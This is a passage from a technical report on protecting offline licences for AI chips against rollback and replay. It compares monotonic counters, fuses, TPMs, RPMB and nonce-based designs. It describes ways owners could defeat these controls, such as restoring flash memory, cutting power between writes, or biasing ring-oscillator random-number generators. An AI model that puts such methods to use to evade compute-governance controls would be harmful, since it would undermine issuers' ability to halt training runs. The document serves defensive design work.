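The remaining allowance needs protection as well as the licence ID. If the owner can restore the allowance to its value just after the chip accepted licence 57, the chip can keep working without receiving the licence again.

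Adding a serial number, a date or a hash of the previous record doesn't solve the problem, because restoring an old copy of the record restores those too. The chip needs something outside the record to check it against. Attestation has a similar weakness. An owner can run licence 57 many times, leave the record at 57 and then request a report from the chip. The report will be accurate, but it won't show the repeated use.

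### Two remedies from DRM

*How to Manage Persistent State in DRM Systems* (Shapiro and Vingralek, 2001) is an early analysis of this problem on devices that their users fully control. According to *Enabling Fairer Digital Rights Management with Trusted Computing* (Sadeghi, Wolf and colleagues), its two remedies were to keep the state with an outside service or to give the device a small secure memory and counters that can't go down.

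An outside service could keep the count, and the film player would ask it for permission before each play. Restoring the player's disk would then not reset the count. Sadeghi, Scheibel and colleagues, in *Play it once again, Sam*, decided against this because every use of a licence would need a connection, and because an attack on the service could make everyone's licences unusable at once.

An AI chip could contact such a service less often, perhaps only when it accepts a new licence. But the remaining allowance would still need protection between contacts, and having to go online every few days would remove much of the benefit of an offline licence.

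The second remedy keeps the check inside the device. The secure memory can be small because it doesn't have to hold the whole record. In the InterTrust design, it holds a hash of the database, which stays on an ordinary disk. When the software changes the database, it also updates the hash. An old copy of the database doesn't match the stored hash, so the software rejects it. Maheshwari and colleagues give 16 bytes as an example size for the secure memory. A 64-bit licence ID and a 64-bit allowance also fit in 16 bytes, so an AI chip could keep its whole record there instead of a hash.

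The secure memory has to be protected from its owner as well as from outsiders. An early version of the TPM had a small protected register, but the TPM's owner could write to it. Sadeghi and colleagues rejected the register for licensing because the owner could save its value and restore it later.

### Licences that change hands

Sadeghi and colleagues used "stateful" licences, whose stored terms change with use, to let people lend and resell digital goods. In one example, a man listens to two free previews of a song, buys it and lends it to a friend for a week, during which his own copy doesn't play.

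State reset does more damage when a licence can be transferred between devices. The seller's device marks its copy of the licence as invalid before sending the licence to the buyer. If the seller then restores an earlier record, both of them have a working licence, and the buyer can resell the licence and do the same. Offline licences for AI chips avoid this duplication if each one is valid only on a single named chip.

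The researchers built a working system on ordinary PC hardware. A small security kernel, separate from the main operating system, kept an encrypted index of licences on the hard disk. The index had to match a counter in the TPM, so the system could recognise an old copy. A local defence against restoring old copies was therefore already practical in 2007, though the researchers expected a TPM to give only limited protection against hardware attacks. They also found no explanation in the public documentation for Microsoft, Apple and Authentica's rights-management systems of how those systems resisted replay, the reuse of a message or record that was valid once.

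Replay was still a problem for DRM in 2025. *Narrowbeer* (Roudot and Sabt, 2025) describes flaws in how the desktop version of Google's Widevine checked whether licences were new and when they expired. Tests on real streaming services confirmed that subscribers could create licences that never expired and that people without a subscription could reuse them. The attack replayed the licence itself rather than restoring a stored record. Desktop Widevine also runs entirely in software, so its failure is only weak evidence about a chip with protected memory.

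A device can block a repeated licence by keeping a list of those it has accepted. That works only if the owner can't restore an earlier version of the list.

### Copied disks and virtual machines

Restoring an earlier record is especially easy when the software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that exists as files on a real one. Administrators routinely save a snapshot of a virtual machine and return to it when an update goes wrong. If a licence manager keeps its usage count inside the virtual machine, returning to the snapshot restores the earlier count. It also restores any hidden copies of the count, the last-seen time, and any files whose dates might have exposed a clock rollback.

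Software can check whether a licensed disk has been copied to a second computer by comparing that computer's hardware identifiers with those in the licence. This check doesn't help when someone restores an earlier copy of the disk on the original computer, because the identifiers still match. Likewise, putting a chip's serial number in its licence stops other chips from using the licence but doesn't stop the original chip from using it twice.

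A software vendor can keep the count outside the virtual machine, on a licence server or in a hardware key. An AI chip that keeps its record in its own memory already has an advantage, because a snapshot of the host computer won't include the record. Storing the record on the host's disk to save money would give up that advantage.

### The iPhone 5c passcode counter

Restoring an earlier record in a separate memory chip is harder than restoring a file, but one experiment shows that it can be only slightly harder. Apple's iPhone 5c makes its user wait after several wrong passcodes, and the user can set it to delete its data after ten. In March 2016, while the FBI was trying to unlock an attacker's phone, the FBI's director told reporters that restoring the phone's flash memory to reset the count of wrong passcodes would not work.

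Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, used parts that cost under $100 to restore the phone's memory to its state before the wrong passcode guesses, which gave him more attempts. He calculated that trying every four-digit passcode would take at most about 20 hours, and every six-digit passcode about three months. The $100 doesn't include the laboratory instruments and spare phones he also used, or reflect the skill involved.

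Skorobogatov did not break the phone's encryption. Its key depends on a secret inside the main processor, so he still needed the original phone to test each guess. The phone's security also depended on the separate flash chip always returning the latest data, and this assumption failed. He suggested stronger authentication between the processor and the memory, including a challenge that replaying an old reply would not satisfy.

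An AI chip that kept its licence record in ordinary off-chip flash would depend on the same assumption, and its owner would need far fewer resets than someone guessing a passcode. Trying every four-digit passcode at six guesses per reset takes up to 1,667 resets, while running an AI chip for a year on one 5.8-day licence takes about 62. Flash of this kind survives a few thousand rewrites, so at that rate it would take decades to wear out.

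The number of chips is a more serious obstacle. Skorobogatov worked on a few phones by hand, and he warned that the work could damage the memory and the main circuit board. Suppose an owner of 100,000 AI chips needs one hour of skilled work per chip. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 50 person-years, or $5 million at $100,000 per person-year. If the chips are worth $25,000 each, the labour comes to 0.2 per cent of their $2.5 billion total value. Ruining 5 per cent of the chips would cost much more, $125 million, but even that might be acceptable to an owner with no other way to use the rest.

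These costs assume that one modification lets the owner reset a chip repeatedly without further manual work. If someone had to open each server every 5.8 days, the attack would be much less practical. The iPhone study is strong evidence against trusting ordinary off-chip flash, but it doesn't establish the cost of defeating a whole cluster.

### Erasure and blank records

Some people who work on offline licensing consider restoring an old record more dangerous than erasing the current one, because a chip can treat a blank record as suspicious, but nothing in an old record shows that it has been restored.

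| What the chip finds | Does a signature check detect it? | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A blank record | Yes, the signature is missing | Failed memory |
| A damaged record | Yes, the signature doesn't match | A power cut during writing |
| Another chip's record | Yes, if the record names its chip | A repair with used parts |
| An older record from the same chip | No | A repair that restored a backup |

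The argument is sound only if a blank record gives the owner no permission to run the chip. If the firmware read a blank as "highest used ID = 0", an owner who had kept all 57 licences could use every one again and get about 330 more days of use from the chip. Erasing the record would then be at least as harmful as restoring an old copy, and easier, because the owner wouldn't need to have saved one.

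A new chip's record is also blank, so the firmware cannot treat every blank record as a fault. The manufacturer could write a first signed record and mark the chip as initialised by blowing an eFuse, an on-chip bit that the chip can write once and never erase. From then on, the firmware would treat a blank record as a fault. Without a permanent mark, an owner could erase the record and make a used chip look new.

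An alarm alone won't deter an attacker, who can experiment on a few chips, learn what triggers it and change the method before touching the rest. A warning stored in the same memory as the licence record would also be lost the next time that memory is erased. It is safer for the chip to do no licensed work without a valid record. The owner then loses whatever allowance was left each time they erase the record.

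Reinstalling the whole platform in the system that Sadeghi and colleagues built similarly deleted both the keys and the record of used licences, so the old licences and the content they covered became inaccessible. This prevented users from cheating by reinstalling, but an honest customer who reinstalled could lose music they had paid for.

### When the memory fails innocently

A chip usually can't tell deliberate erasure from a memory fault, so the same rule has to apply to both. Maheshwari and colleagues leave open what a device should do after it detects tampering. For an AI chip, a reasonable response is to stop licensed work, cancel the remaining allowance and let the issuer authorise a restart.

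That response would take little chip time from honest owners if faults are rare and the issuer replies promptly. If one chip in 1,000 lost its record each year, a cluster of 100,000 would have 100 faults a year, about two a week. If each fault wasted half of a 5.8-day licence on average, the cluster would lose 290 chip-days a year out of 36.5 million, less than a thousandth of one per cent. Permanently disabling those chips instead would destroy $2.5 million of hardware a year at the price assumed above.

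A chip that restarts with a blank record after a fault has no evidence that it has already used licence 57, so it must not accept a saved licence as its new starting point. It needs a message that the issuer has signed since the fault. The chip could verify this by including a fresh random number in its request and checking that the signed message contains it. The message would also set the chip's record of the highest used ID.

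The issuer should count the lost licence as fully used. Otherwise an owner could run a chip until its allowance was almost gone, erase the record and ask for a free replacement. An issuer who rations licences by the month could send the next one early without increasing the monthly total.

Power cuts create a different problem, because the chip accepts a licence in two steps: recording the licence ID and adding the new allowance. If it adds the allowance first and loses power before recording the ID, the owner can use the licence twice, and a dishonest owner could cut the power at that moment on purpose. Petrie's design records the ID first, so at worst an honest owner loses one licence.

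A second copy of the record would protect against some faults, but the chip must not fall back on an out-of-date copy. Otherwise an owner could damage the newer copy to make the chip restore the older one. The chip could update both copies before starting licensed work and, if they later disagreed, use the higher licence ID and the lower allowance. This helps with accidental damage, but an owner who can restore old versions of both copies can still bypass it.

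An attacker could also replay an old record by restoring it from a backup. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that an attacker could fake a disk failure to do this, and they recommend making frequent backups and banning the restoration of old ones. Their database might hold a customer's whole purchase history, so losing it would be serious. An AI chip's record holds at most a few days of permission, which the issuer can replace, so the designer can leave out backups.

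## Counters that only go up, and where a chip can keep them

A chip can recognise an old copy of its record by comparing it with a monotonic counter, a number that the owner can't turn back. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) defines such a counter by two commands, Read and Increment. The value must survive a loss of power, and no series of commands may return the counter to an earlier value. If several commands arrive together, the counter must behave as if they had come one at a time.

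The first example is a prepaid balance stored on a customer's own device. Whenever a shop changes the balance, it increments the device's counter, then signs the new balance and the new counter value together. The next shop accepts the balance only if the signed counter value equals the counter's current value.

An AI chip can protect its licence record in the same way. Suppose the counter stands at 412 and the signed record reads "highest used ID = 56, counter = 412". The owner copies this record. The chip then accepts licence 57, raises the counter to 413 and signs a new record with that value. If the owner restores the copy, its signature is still valid, but the chip rejects it because 412 doesn't match 413. The record can therefore sit on an ordinary disk. The chip only has to protect its signing key and the counter, which needs a few bytes at most.

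### Places to keep the counter

| Place | Capacity | Wear | Speed | What an owner could interfere with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eFuses or antifuses on the chip | Tens or hundreds of spare bits on existing chips | One write per bit | Well under a second per bit | The voltage supply for writing |
| Battery-backed volatile memory | Kilobytes or more | None in practice | Nanoseconds | The battery, and the wiring if the memory is outside the chip |
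| TPM (version 1.2) | Four counters and 1,280 bytes | About 100,000 memory writes | One increment every five seconds; 34 to 82 milliseconds per memory write | The link to the AI chip, or the whole TPM |
| Flash with authenticated writes | Usually 128 kilobytes to 16 megabytes | Thousands of rewrites per cell | Milliseconds | The shared key, or the flash behind its controller |

An eFuse is a thin conducting link that a burst of current changes permanently, and an antifuse is a thin insulating layer that a high voltage breaks down. A chip can keep a count by blowing one eFuse or antifuse for each increment, then counting how many it has blown. O'Gara and colleagues call this unary counting, and think it is practical only for numbers that rise slowly, such as the number of licences a chip has accepted.

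The fuses are on the same silicon as the circuits they control, so an owner has no exposed wire to tap. Writing to the fuses is more vulnerable. Petrie notes that antifuses need a high-voltage source outside the security circuit, and that an attacker may be able to disable it, which would stop the count from rising. To guard against this, the chip can read the fuse back and grant no allowance until it reads as blown. The attacker would then also have to falsify a reading inside the chip.

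Battery-backed memory never wears out, so it could track the remaining allowance continuously. Removing the battery erases the memory, but the owner gains nothing if the chip treats a blank record as a fault. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a version without a battery, in which a capacitor powers the chip long enough to copy the counter to flash when it switches off. The chip would also save the counter at regular intervals, such as every hour. After any start without a proper final save, it should deduct an hour of allowance, much as a TPM raises some of its counters after an unplanned shutdown. Hourly saves come to 43,800 writes over five years. The flash would need its own protection to stop the owner from restoring an earlier copy of the counter.

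A TPM has less room and wears out sooner. Parno, Lorch and colleagues calculated in *Memoir* (2011) that a program writing to a TPM's memory once a second would wear it out in under 28 hours. Licensing needs far fewer writes. A chip that wrote once for each 5.8-day licence would make 316 writes in five years, and even one that wrote hourly would make fewer than 100,000.

The larger difficulty is that a TPM is usually a separate chip, connected by wires the owner can reach. Sarmenta and colleagues protect the counter's readings with a nonce and a signature. The AI chip would also need to store its TPM's public key permanently, because otherwise the owner could attach a different TPM whose counter matched an older record. With both precautions, cutting the link only stops the AI chip, and an attacker has to break into one of the two chips to gain anything.

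Phones and other devices often use flash with a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a small area that accepts only authenticated writes. The processor and the storage device share a secret key, which the manufacturer installs once. Each write request includes the current value of a write counter and a code computed with the key. After a successful write, the storage device raises the counter, so it rejects the same request if someone sends it again. Reads use a nonce, as with the TPM.

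This is close to what Skorobogatov recommended after resetting the iPhone's flash memory. But the storage device's controller usually keeps the data and the write counter in the same flash, so an attacker who bypassed the controller could restore earlier copies of both. The AI chip must also refuse to install its key in a replacement storage device, or the owner could fit a new one and start from a blank record. RPMB is a reasonable defence against an owner who controls the software, but its protection against one who can open the storage device depends heavily on the packaging.

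### Rewritable memory on leading-edge chips

A few bytes of rewritable nonvolatile memory on the AI chip itself would avoid most of these compromises, but the manufacturing processes for the fastest chips don't yet offer it. Yole Group's *emerging NVMs reaffirm their potential* describes an industry consensus that flash built into logic chips may end at the 28 or 22 nm generation because of cost. A 28 nm chip with built-in flash needs about 40 photomasks, the patterned plates used to print its layers, and finer processes need more. NVIDIA's H100 is made on a much later 5 nm-class process.

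The main replacements are magnetic memory (MRAM) and resistive memory (RRAM), both several generations behind the fastest logic. TSMC, which manufactures most leading AI chips, completed automotive qualification of its 16 nm MRAM in 2025, according to its annual report for that year. Fewer than one chip in a million failed after a million write cycles. TSMC's previous annual report described MRAM at 12 and 5 nm and RRAM at 6 nm as still in development.

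Others have gone a little further. In March, *Advancing Automotive Memory* (Nenni, 2026) described a working 128-megabit MRAM at 8 nm. In May, MRAM-Info's *Embedded MRAM* reported an AI chip for small devices that uses Samsung's 8 nm version, which its developers presented as a step towards the first commercial use in Asia. Evertiq reported that Samsung's published plan was to reach 5 nm by 2027. Logic is already in volume production at 3 and 2 nm, so a designer of a leading AI chip can't count on rewritable memory on the main die.

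The designer could instead put the memory on a small, older-generation die inside the same package. A million write cycles would be enough, since saving the remaining allowance every three minutes for five years takes 876,000 writes. The connection between the two dies would need the same authentication as a link to a TPM, but an attacker would have to open the package to reach it.

### The fuse budget

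Petrie suggested in 2024 that firmware on chips already in use could record licences in unused eFuses, the same kind of memory that holds the version ratchet, a stored minimum firmware version that can rise but not fall. He guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. NVIDIA's public documentation implies that the H100 has protected memory of this kind but doesn't specify how much is free.

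Suppose a chip has 100 spare fuse bits and uses one for each licence. For the bits to last five years, or 1,825 days, each licence must cover at least 18.25 days on average. Daily licences would need 1,825 bits. No encoding can reduce that number, because every change to the record blows at least one fuse, and blown fuses can't be restored.

Longer licences weaken the issuer's control, because an owner who has just renewed can keep using the chips for the full term. The last column below shows how much computation 100,000 chips could do in that time, at the earlier rate of 4×10^14 useful operations per second.

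| Spare bits | Shortest licence over five years | Operations by 100,000 chips on one licence each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 182 days | 6.3×10^26 |
| 100 | 18 days | 6.3×10^25 |
| 316 | 5.8 days | 2.0×10^25 |
| 1,825 | 1 day | 3.5×10^24 |

With 100 bits, a cluster of that size could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations several times over after its last renewal. With ten bits, it could also pass the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order. Having few fuses still stops smuggled chips eventually, but it gives an issuer little power to halt a training run in an emergency.

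Unary counting also requires the issuer to number licences without gaps. In Petrie's basic design, a chip accepts any licence whose ID is higher than the highest it has used, so gaps do no harm. But a row of fuses stores only a count. Suppose 57 fuses are blown and the chip accepts licence 60. If it blows one fuse, the count rises to 58, and the owner can use licence 60 again. If it blows three, the owner can't reuse the licence, but two fuses are wasted. The chip should therefore accept only the licence whose ID is one higher than its count.

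Each chip then needs its own unbroken sequence of licence IDs. O'Gara and colleagues describe IDs that rise with every licence issued to an operator, which wouldn't work for an operator with more than one chip. If a licence is lost in transit, the issuer can safely send another with the same ID, since the chip will accept only one of them.

Restarts also use up fuses. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence, because it has no secure place to store the remaining allowance. A chip that restarted every 18 days would therefore use 100 fuses in five years, even with longer licences. If it restarted at random, once a month on average, each licence would have to cover about 28 days for 100 fuses to last five years.

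A designer could save some of that lost time by splitting the fuses into two rows, 60 to count licences and 40 to count restarts. Before a planned shutdown, the chip would stop work and sign its remaining allowance together with the restart count. When it came back on, it would check the count and blow the next restart fuse before using the saved allowance, so the owner couldn't restore the same allowance twice. This permits 40 restarts without loss, but each licence has to last 30 days instead of 18.

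A new chip can have much more write-once memory. In June 2025 the memory designer eMemory announced write-once memory for TSMC's 3 nm process in blocks of up to 4K × 40 bits, according to AnySilicon's *eMemory's NeoFuse OTP Qualifies on TSMC's N3P Process* (2025). At one bit per licence, the largest block's 163,840 bits are enough for a licence every 16 minutes for five years. The limit of 100 licences is therefore mostly a problem for existing chips.

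It could return in a design that gives each security block its own counter. Petrie's 2025 proposal for security blocks throughout the chip includes such a variant, with about 2,000 antifuse bits per block to cover daily licences for five years. A thousand security blocks would need two million bits, the capacity of a dozen of eMemory's largest memory blocks.

Intel's engineers allowed for licence storage filling up. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand Troubleshooting* lists an error for a processor without enough memory for another licence, with instructions to contact support. The list doesn't show how often this happened. On Demand licences switched on features, and a customer might install only a few, whereas an AI chip with 5.8-day licences would need more than 60 a year. According to another message on the list, the processor needs a full power cycle before the next installation. If a chip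 lost its allowance at shutdown, that rule would prevent the customer from loading the next licence early without losing the rest of the current one.

### Many counters from one small memory

An AI chip may need more than one counter, for example if several issuers each number their own licences or if one security processor serves all eight accelerators in a server. TPM 1.2 has room for four counters, but after a program increments one, the others can't change until the computer restarts.

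Sarmenta and colleagues first worked within this limit by using a single TPM counter as a shared clock. A virtual counter's value is the clock's value at that counter's latest increment, and a signed certificate records every increment. To read a virtual counter, a user must check that none of the certificates issued since its latest increment belongs to the same counter. The list of certificates to check can grow without limit if one counter isn't incremented while others are.

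Their better scheme uses a hash tree, with only the hash at the top in protected memory. Take four virtual counters, A = 7, B = 3, C = 12 and D = 0. The owner's disk holds the counters and the tree. The security chip holds only the root, R:

- hA, hB, hC and hD are the hashes of the four counters, including their names and values.
- hAB is the hash of hA and hB together, and hCD is the hash of hC and hD.
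- R is the hash of hAB and hCD.

To raise C from 12 to 13, the computer sends the security chip C's current value, hD and hAB. The security chip then proceeds as follows:

1. It hashes C = 12 to get hC, combines that with hD to get hCD, and combines hCD with hAB to get a root.
2. It compares this root with R and stops if they differ.
3. It repeats the calculation with C = 13 and the same hD and hAB.
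4. It replaces R with the new root and returns a signed message with C's new value and the user's nonce.

If the owner later restores the disk to the state in which C was 12, the old values produce the old root, which no longer matches. The owner can't find false values for hD and hAB that would make the old C produce the current root without breaking the hash function. The work grows slowly with the number of counters. A tree with 32 levels above its leaves supports about four billion counters, and each update needs 32 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes in the 2006 design.

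The tree needed a new TPM command, so it was a proposal for future hardware. It also needs rewritable memory for the root. A designer who has only fuses could sign the root together with the fuse count, but every change to any virtual counter would then blow a fuse. The tree provides more counters but no more increments, so it doesn't help a chip with 100 spare bits.

Sarmenta and colleagues also proposed "count-limited objects", such as a key that a TPM will use at most *n* times. Such a key is close to an offline licence, but the TPM performs the limited operation itself. An AI chip would have to connect its counter to work done elsewhere on the chip, and an attacker could target that connection.

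### When the power fails between two writes

Binding a record to a counter takes two writes, and the power may fail between them. Parno and colleagues describe how updating the counter first can permanently disable the chip. If the counter reads 413 but the newest record on the disk contains 412, the chip will reject every record the owner can supply. Writing the record first avoids this, since the old record still matches the counter. But an owner who cut the power on purpose could then collect several signed records for 413, each from a different request, and choose among them later.

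Memoir solves the problem by replacing the count with a summary of every request the protected program has handled. If r_n is the latest request and S_(n−1) the previous summary, the new summary is

S_n = Hash(S_(n−1) ‖ r_n),

where ‖ means that the two values are joined before hashing. The computer saves the current record and the new request to disk, and the program then updates the summary in protected memory before it acts. After a crash, the program accepts the previous record only with the same request, because no other request would produce the stored summary. It then repeats the request and arrives at the same result.

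Repeating a request is safe in Memoir because the owner learns nothing new from it, but it is not safe when the request releases computing time. If the last request released an hour of allowance, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes, have the chip repeat the request, and get another hour, as many times as they liked. An AI chip that used Memoir's method would have to restore the record after a crash but cancel any allowance the repeated request released.

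A faster version of Memoir keeps most of the summary in a volatile register of the TPM and writes to nonvolatile memory only twice per start. Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would then last more than 136 years. This version needs a backup power supply to save the summary during a power cut. If someone disconnects that supply, a marker in the memory shows that the final save is missing, and the program won't continue. Licensing writes to nonvolatile memory too rarely to need this version, and an honest owner would have to maintain the extra power supply.

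*Ariadne*, a 2016 paper by Raoul Strackx and Frank Piessens, reduced wear to the theoretical minimum of one changed bit per update. An ordinary binary counter changes four bits when it goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000). Ariadne can use a Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ by one bit, so a power cut in the middle of a write leaves either the old value or the new one, not a mixture. Ariadne also ensures that once a program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or doesn't advance, so an owner can't collect results from alternative inputs. A row of fuses also changes one bit at a time, so a fuse counter gets the same protection from half-finished writes.

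Parno and colleagues produced machine-checked proofs of Memoir's safety. The proofs assume an attacker who controls the computer's software, disk and power supply but can't carry out sophisticated attacks on the hardware. This description fits many dishonest owners of AI chips, but not those with a well-equipped laboratory.

### Spreading the counter over several machines

Intel once supplied monotonic counters for SGX enclaves through the same service as its trusted clock. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) measured these counters in *ROTE* and found that an increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and a read took 60 to 140. The memory that stored the counters became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. A program that incremented a counter every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in three days, and one that did so every minute would reach it in two years.

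Those figures would be acceptable for a licence counter, but storing the counters outside the processor would be a bigger problem. They were in a flash chip that also held the computer's start-up firmware. Removing the battery for the start-up settings deleted every counter, as did reinstalling Intel's software. If a licensing program then created a new counter at zero, the owner's earlier usage would no longer count.

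Matetic and colleagues proposed that machines keep counters for one another. When an enclave changes its state, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it requests the latest value from them and compares that with its saved state. To tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* that don't respond, the group needs *f* + 2*u* + 1 members, so four machines can tolerate one of each. On a local network, an update took one or two milliseconds.

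According to *ROTE* (2017), an attacker can defeat this only by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state. That is a strong guarantee when the machines belong to different people, but the owner of a licensed cluster may hold all of them. If resetting the whole cluster took half an hour, doing it at the end of every 5.8-day licence would take up about 0.4 per cent of the cluster's working time.

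Newer systems make this kind of protection easier to use but don't remove the difficulty. *Rollbaccine* (2025) automatically copies disk writes to other machines, which protects existing programs without changes to their code. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) shows how a group can recover without trusted counters or durable storage, even if any number of its members return to old states. This works only if such returns don't happen too often, and in a cluster with one owner, the owner decides how often they happen.

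Rollback is still a problem. *MammothDP* (November 2026) treats it as a severe and practical threat to programs that limit how much private information they reveal. A server's operator could restore such a program to an earlier state and make it reveal more than its limit.

Outside machines could serve as independent witnesses if the issuer or several rival owners ran them, but the chip would then need a network connection at every renewal and restart. A counter on the chip needs no connection, and an attacker has to defeat it separately on every chip.

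For chips already sold, spare fuses are probably the best place for the licence count, provided the issuer can accept long licences. New chips can support both short licences and frequent restarts, since one licence and one restart every day for five years would use 3,650 write-once bits, about 2 per cent of eMemory's largest 3 nm block. The main reason to add rewritable memory to the package would then be to preserve unused allowance through sudden power cuts. An external TPM or RPMB is a weaker choice against an owner who can open the server, because breaking one small, widely available part could let them reset the count.

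## Licences tied to a fresh random number

If a chip keeps no long-term record of its licences, its owner has no old record to restore. In 2024 Petrie suggested this approach for chips that lack secure nonvolatile memory. Such a chip would ask the issuer for permission each time it started, and would include new random data in each request so that an old reply wouldn't work. Petrie's 2025 design, which has thousands of security blocks, makes this fallback the normal way to license a chip.

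### The exchange

1. The chip generates a nonce and keeps it in volatile memory.
2. The owner passes the nonce to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The chip checks the signature and the nonce, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the chip stops working at zero.

The allowance is also stored in volatile memory, so it starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, because the chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Sending an "off" signal would be less reliable, since a stolen chip may be in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from any network.

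Suppose the chip generates nonce A, receives a licence for it and works until the allowance runs out. The owner, who has saved the licence and a copy of every disk and flash chip in the server, then presents the licence again. The chip rejects it because it now accepts only a licence for a new nonce, B. Restoring the copies doesn't help, because the nonce and the allowance are stored only in the chip's volatile memory. The owner would have to change that memory while the chip is running, which is far harder than rewriting flash. The chip must also discard nonce A as soon as it accepts the licence, or the owner could use the licence twice without a restart.

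The scheme also makes stockpiling harder, and it does not need a clock to do so. If someone stores 10,000 switched-off chips with a licence for each, the licences will not work later because every chip will start with a new nonce. A chip left on but idle, however, keeps its allowance indefinitely, and its owner can hold one more licence for its pending nonce.

An owner could also load many licences in a row, since each adds to the allowance. The issuer can ration licences, but it can't easily tell whether an owner who asks for another has really had a restart. Capping the allowance counter would be a simple safeguard that would work even if the issuer made mistakes.

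### What restarts cost

A chip loses its allowance whenever it loses power, and it needs a new exchange with the issuer before it can resume work. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 restarts once a month on average, the cluster has about 3,300 restarts a day, or more than two a minute. So although each chip can work for days without contacting the issuer, the operator needs a connection almost all the time. This scheme is therefore less offline than one in which the chip keeps a protected record and can resume by itself after a restart.

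An issuer could reduce the delay by placing a sealed signing device in the data centre. That device would have to limit how much it signs and track what it has already signed, so it would need the protected record that the chips do without. Protecting one device per site is easier than protecting 100,000 chips, but a successful attack on it would unlock every chip at the site.

A counter seems the better choice for a chip with one central licensing circuit and room for a few thousand write-once bits. Nonces are more attractive when a designer wants thousands of separate licensing circuits and would otherwise have to give each one its own protected memory.

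### Thousands of security blocks

Each security block in Petrie's 2025 design has its own allowance, a random-number generator and a signature checker. It also does a small job that the rest of the chip depends on, such as adding numbers or sending data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. Once a block stops doing its job, any calculation that relies on it fails.

The job can be almost anything essential, so designers can put blocks where a slight delay won't slow the chip. They can also put the security transistors right beside the transistors that do the job, so that anyone who tampers with one risks damaging the other. A small controller on the chip could collect the nonces and hand back the licences. It needn't be secure, because an owner who takes it over can drop messages but can't forge a licence.

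Petrie estimates the size of a block from a compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. The circuit has just under 9,000 gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. The random-number generator adds little, since one published version needs only 70 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore take 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

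The signature circuit in Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* needs 285,000 clock cycles for the main step of the calculation. Checking a signature takes roughly two such steps, so a block running at 1 GHz would finish in about 0.6 milliseconds. But the circuit works with 163-bit numbers, and most current systems use 256-bit ones, which need more memory and time.

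Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors per block "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors, calculations that always take the same time, and random masking. The objection about masking doesn't apply to the main design, because masking hides secret keys from someone who measures a chip's power use, and these blocks hold only a public key. They would still need the glitch detectors. But even if each block grew to 200,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5 per cent of the chip, and a designer could use fewer, so the area looks acceptable.

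The number of licences may be a bigger nuisance. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each needs a billion signatures per renewal. The nonces would take up 16 gigabytes and the signatures, at 64 bytes each, about 64 gigabytes. A device that signs 20,000 licences a second would need almost 14 hours, which is too slow for renewal twice a day, so the issuer would need several devices. Alternatively, the issuer could sign one hash tree per chip and send each block a short proof that its nonce is in the tree. This would save signing time but require more data.

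### How likely a nonce is to repeat

If a block generates a nonce that has come up before, an old licence becomes valid again. In the main design, the licence can have been issued for any block, because all blocks check licences against the same public key.

Petrie estimates the risk for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day, over five years. The number of past licences is then

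10^3 × 10^6 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65×10^12.

The paper gives a total of 36×10^12, which is ten times too high. That total would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses to estimate area. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4×10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches a past licence is about 10^-26, not the paper's 10^-25. Both chances are negligible, so the error doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

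An owner can keep requesting new nonces in search of a match. If a billion blocks each produced a new 128-bit nonce every millisecond, the first match would take about three million years on average. With 64-bit nonces, the same blocks would produce about 200 matches in the first millisecond. A length of 128 bits is therefore ample, provided that the numbers are really random.

### When the random numbers aren't random

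The proposed generators use ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. Electrical noise makes the timing of each switch slightly unpredictable, and the generators turn this variation into random bits.

Markettos and Moore (2009), in *The Frequency Injection Attack on Ring-Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generators*, showed that interference through the power supply can remove most of this variation. In a secure microcontroller of a type found in cash machines, the interference reduced the possible values of a 32-bit random number from about four billion to an estimated 225. For 64-bit numbers, about 3,300 remained. The microcontroller reported no fault, and the extra parts for the attack cost tens of dollars. Random numbers from a 2004 bank card failed 160 of 188 statistical tests during the interference, compared with one of 188 normally.

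The owner of a security block with so few possible nonces could easily defeat it, because they would soon have a licence for nearly all of them. The microcontroller dated from 1995, and nobody seems to have published a similar test on a modern AI accelerator, whose power supply is very different. Still, the assumption that failed, that the oscillators vary independently of their power supply, is a general one.

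Petrie proposes combining random bits from several sources, so that the result stays unpredictable if any one of them still works. This helps only if the sources don't fail together. Senden (2015), in *Biasing a ring-oscillator based true random number generator*, found that an electromagnetic signal affected ring oscillators across a whole circuit as well as near the point of interference. Using several ring oscillators on one chip may therefore give little protection, and a source that works on another principle would be better.

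Random-number generators can also fail without an attacker. In 2025 AMD disclosed a fault in the instruction that supplies random numbers on its Zen 5 processors. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7055, October 2025* (2025), the instruction could return zero far too often while reporting success. The 64-bit form worked correctly, and AMD planned to fix the others with an update. A similar fault in a security block whose logic is fixed in silicon would last for the life of the chip, because the manufacturer couldn't update it. The block could reject a nonce of zero, but it couldn't detect other nonces repeated from before its last restart, because it keeps no record of them.

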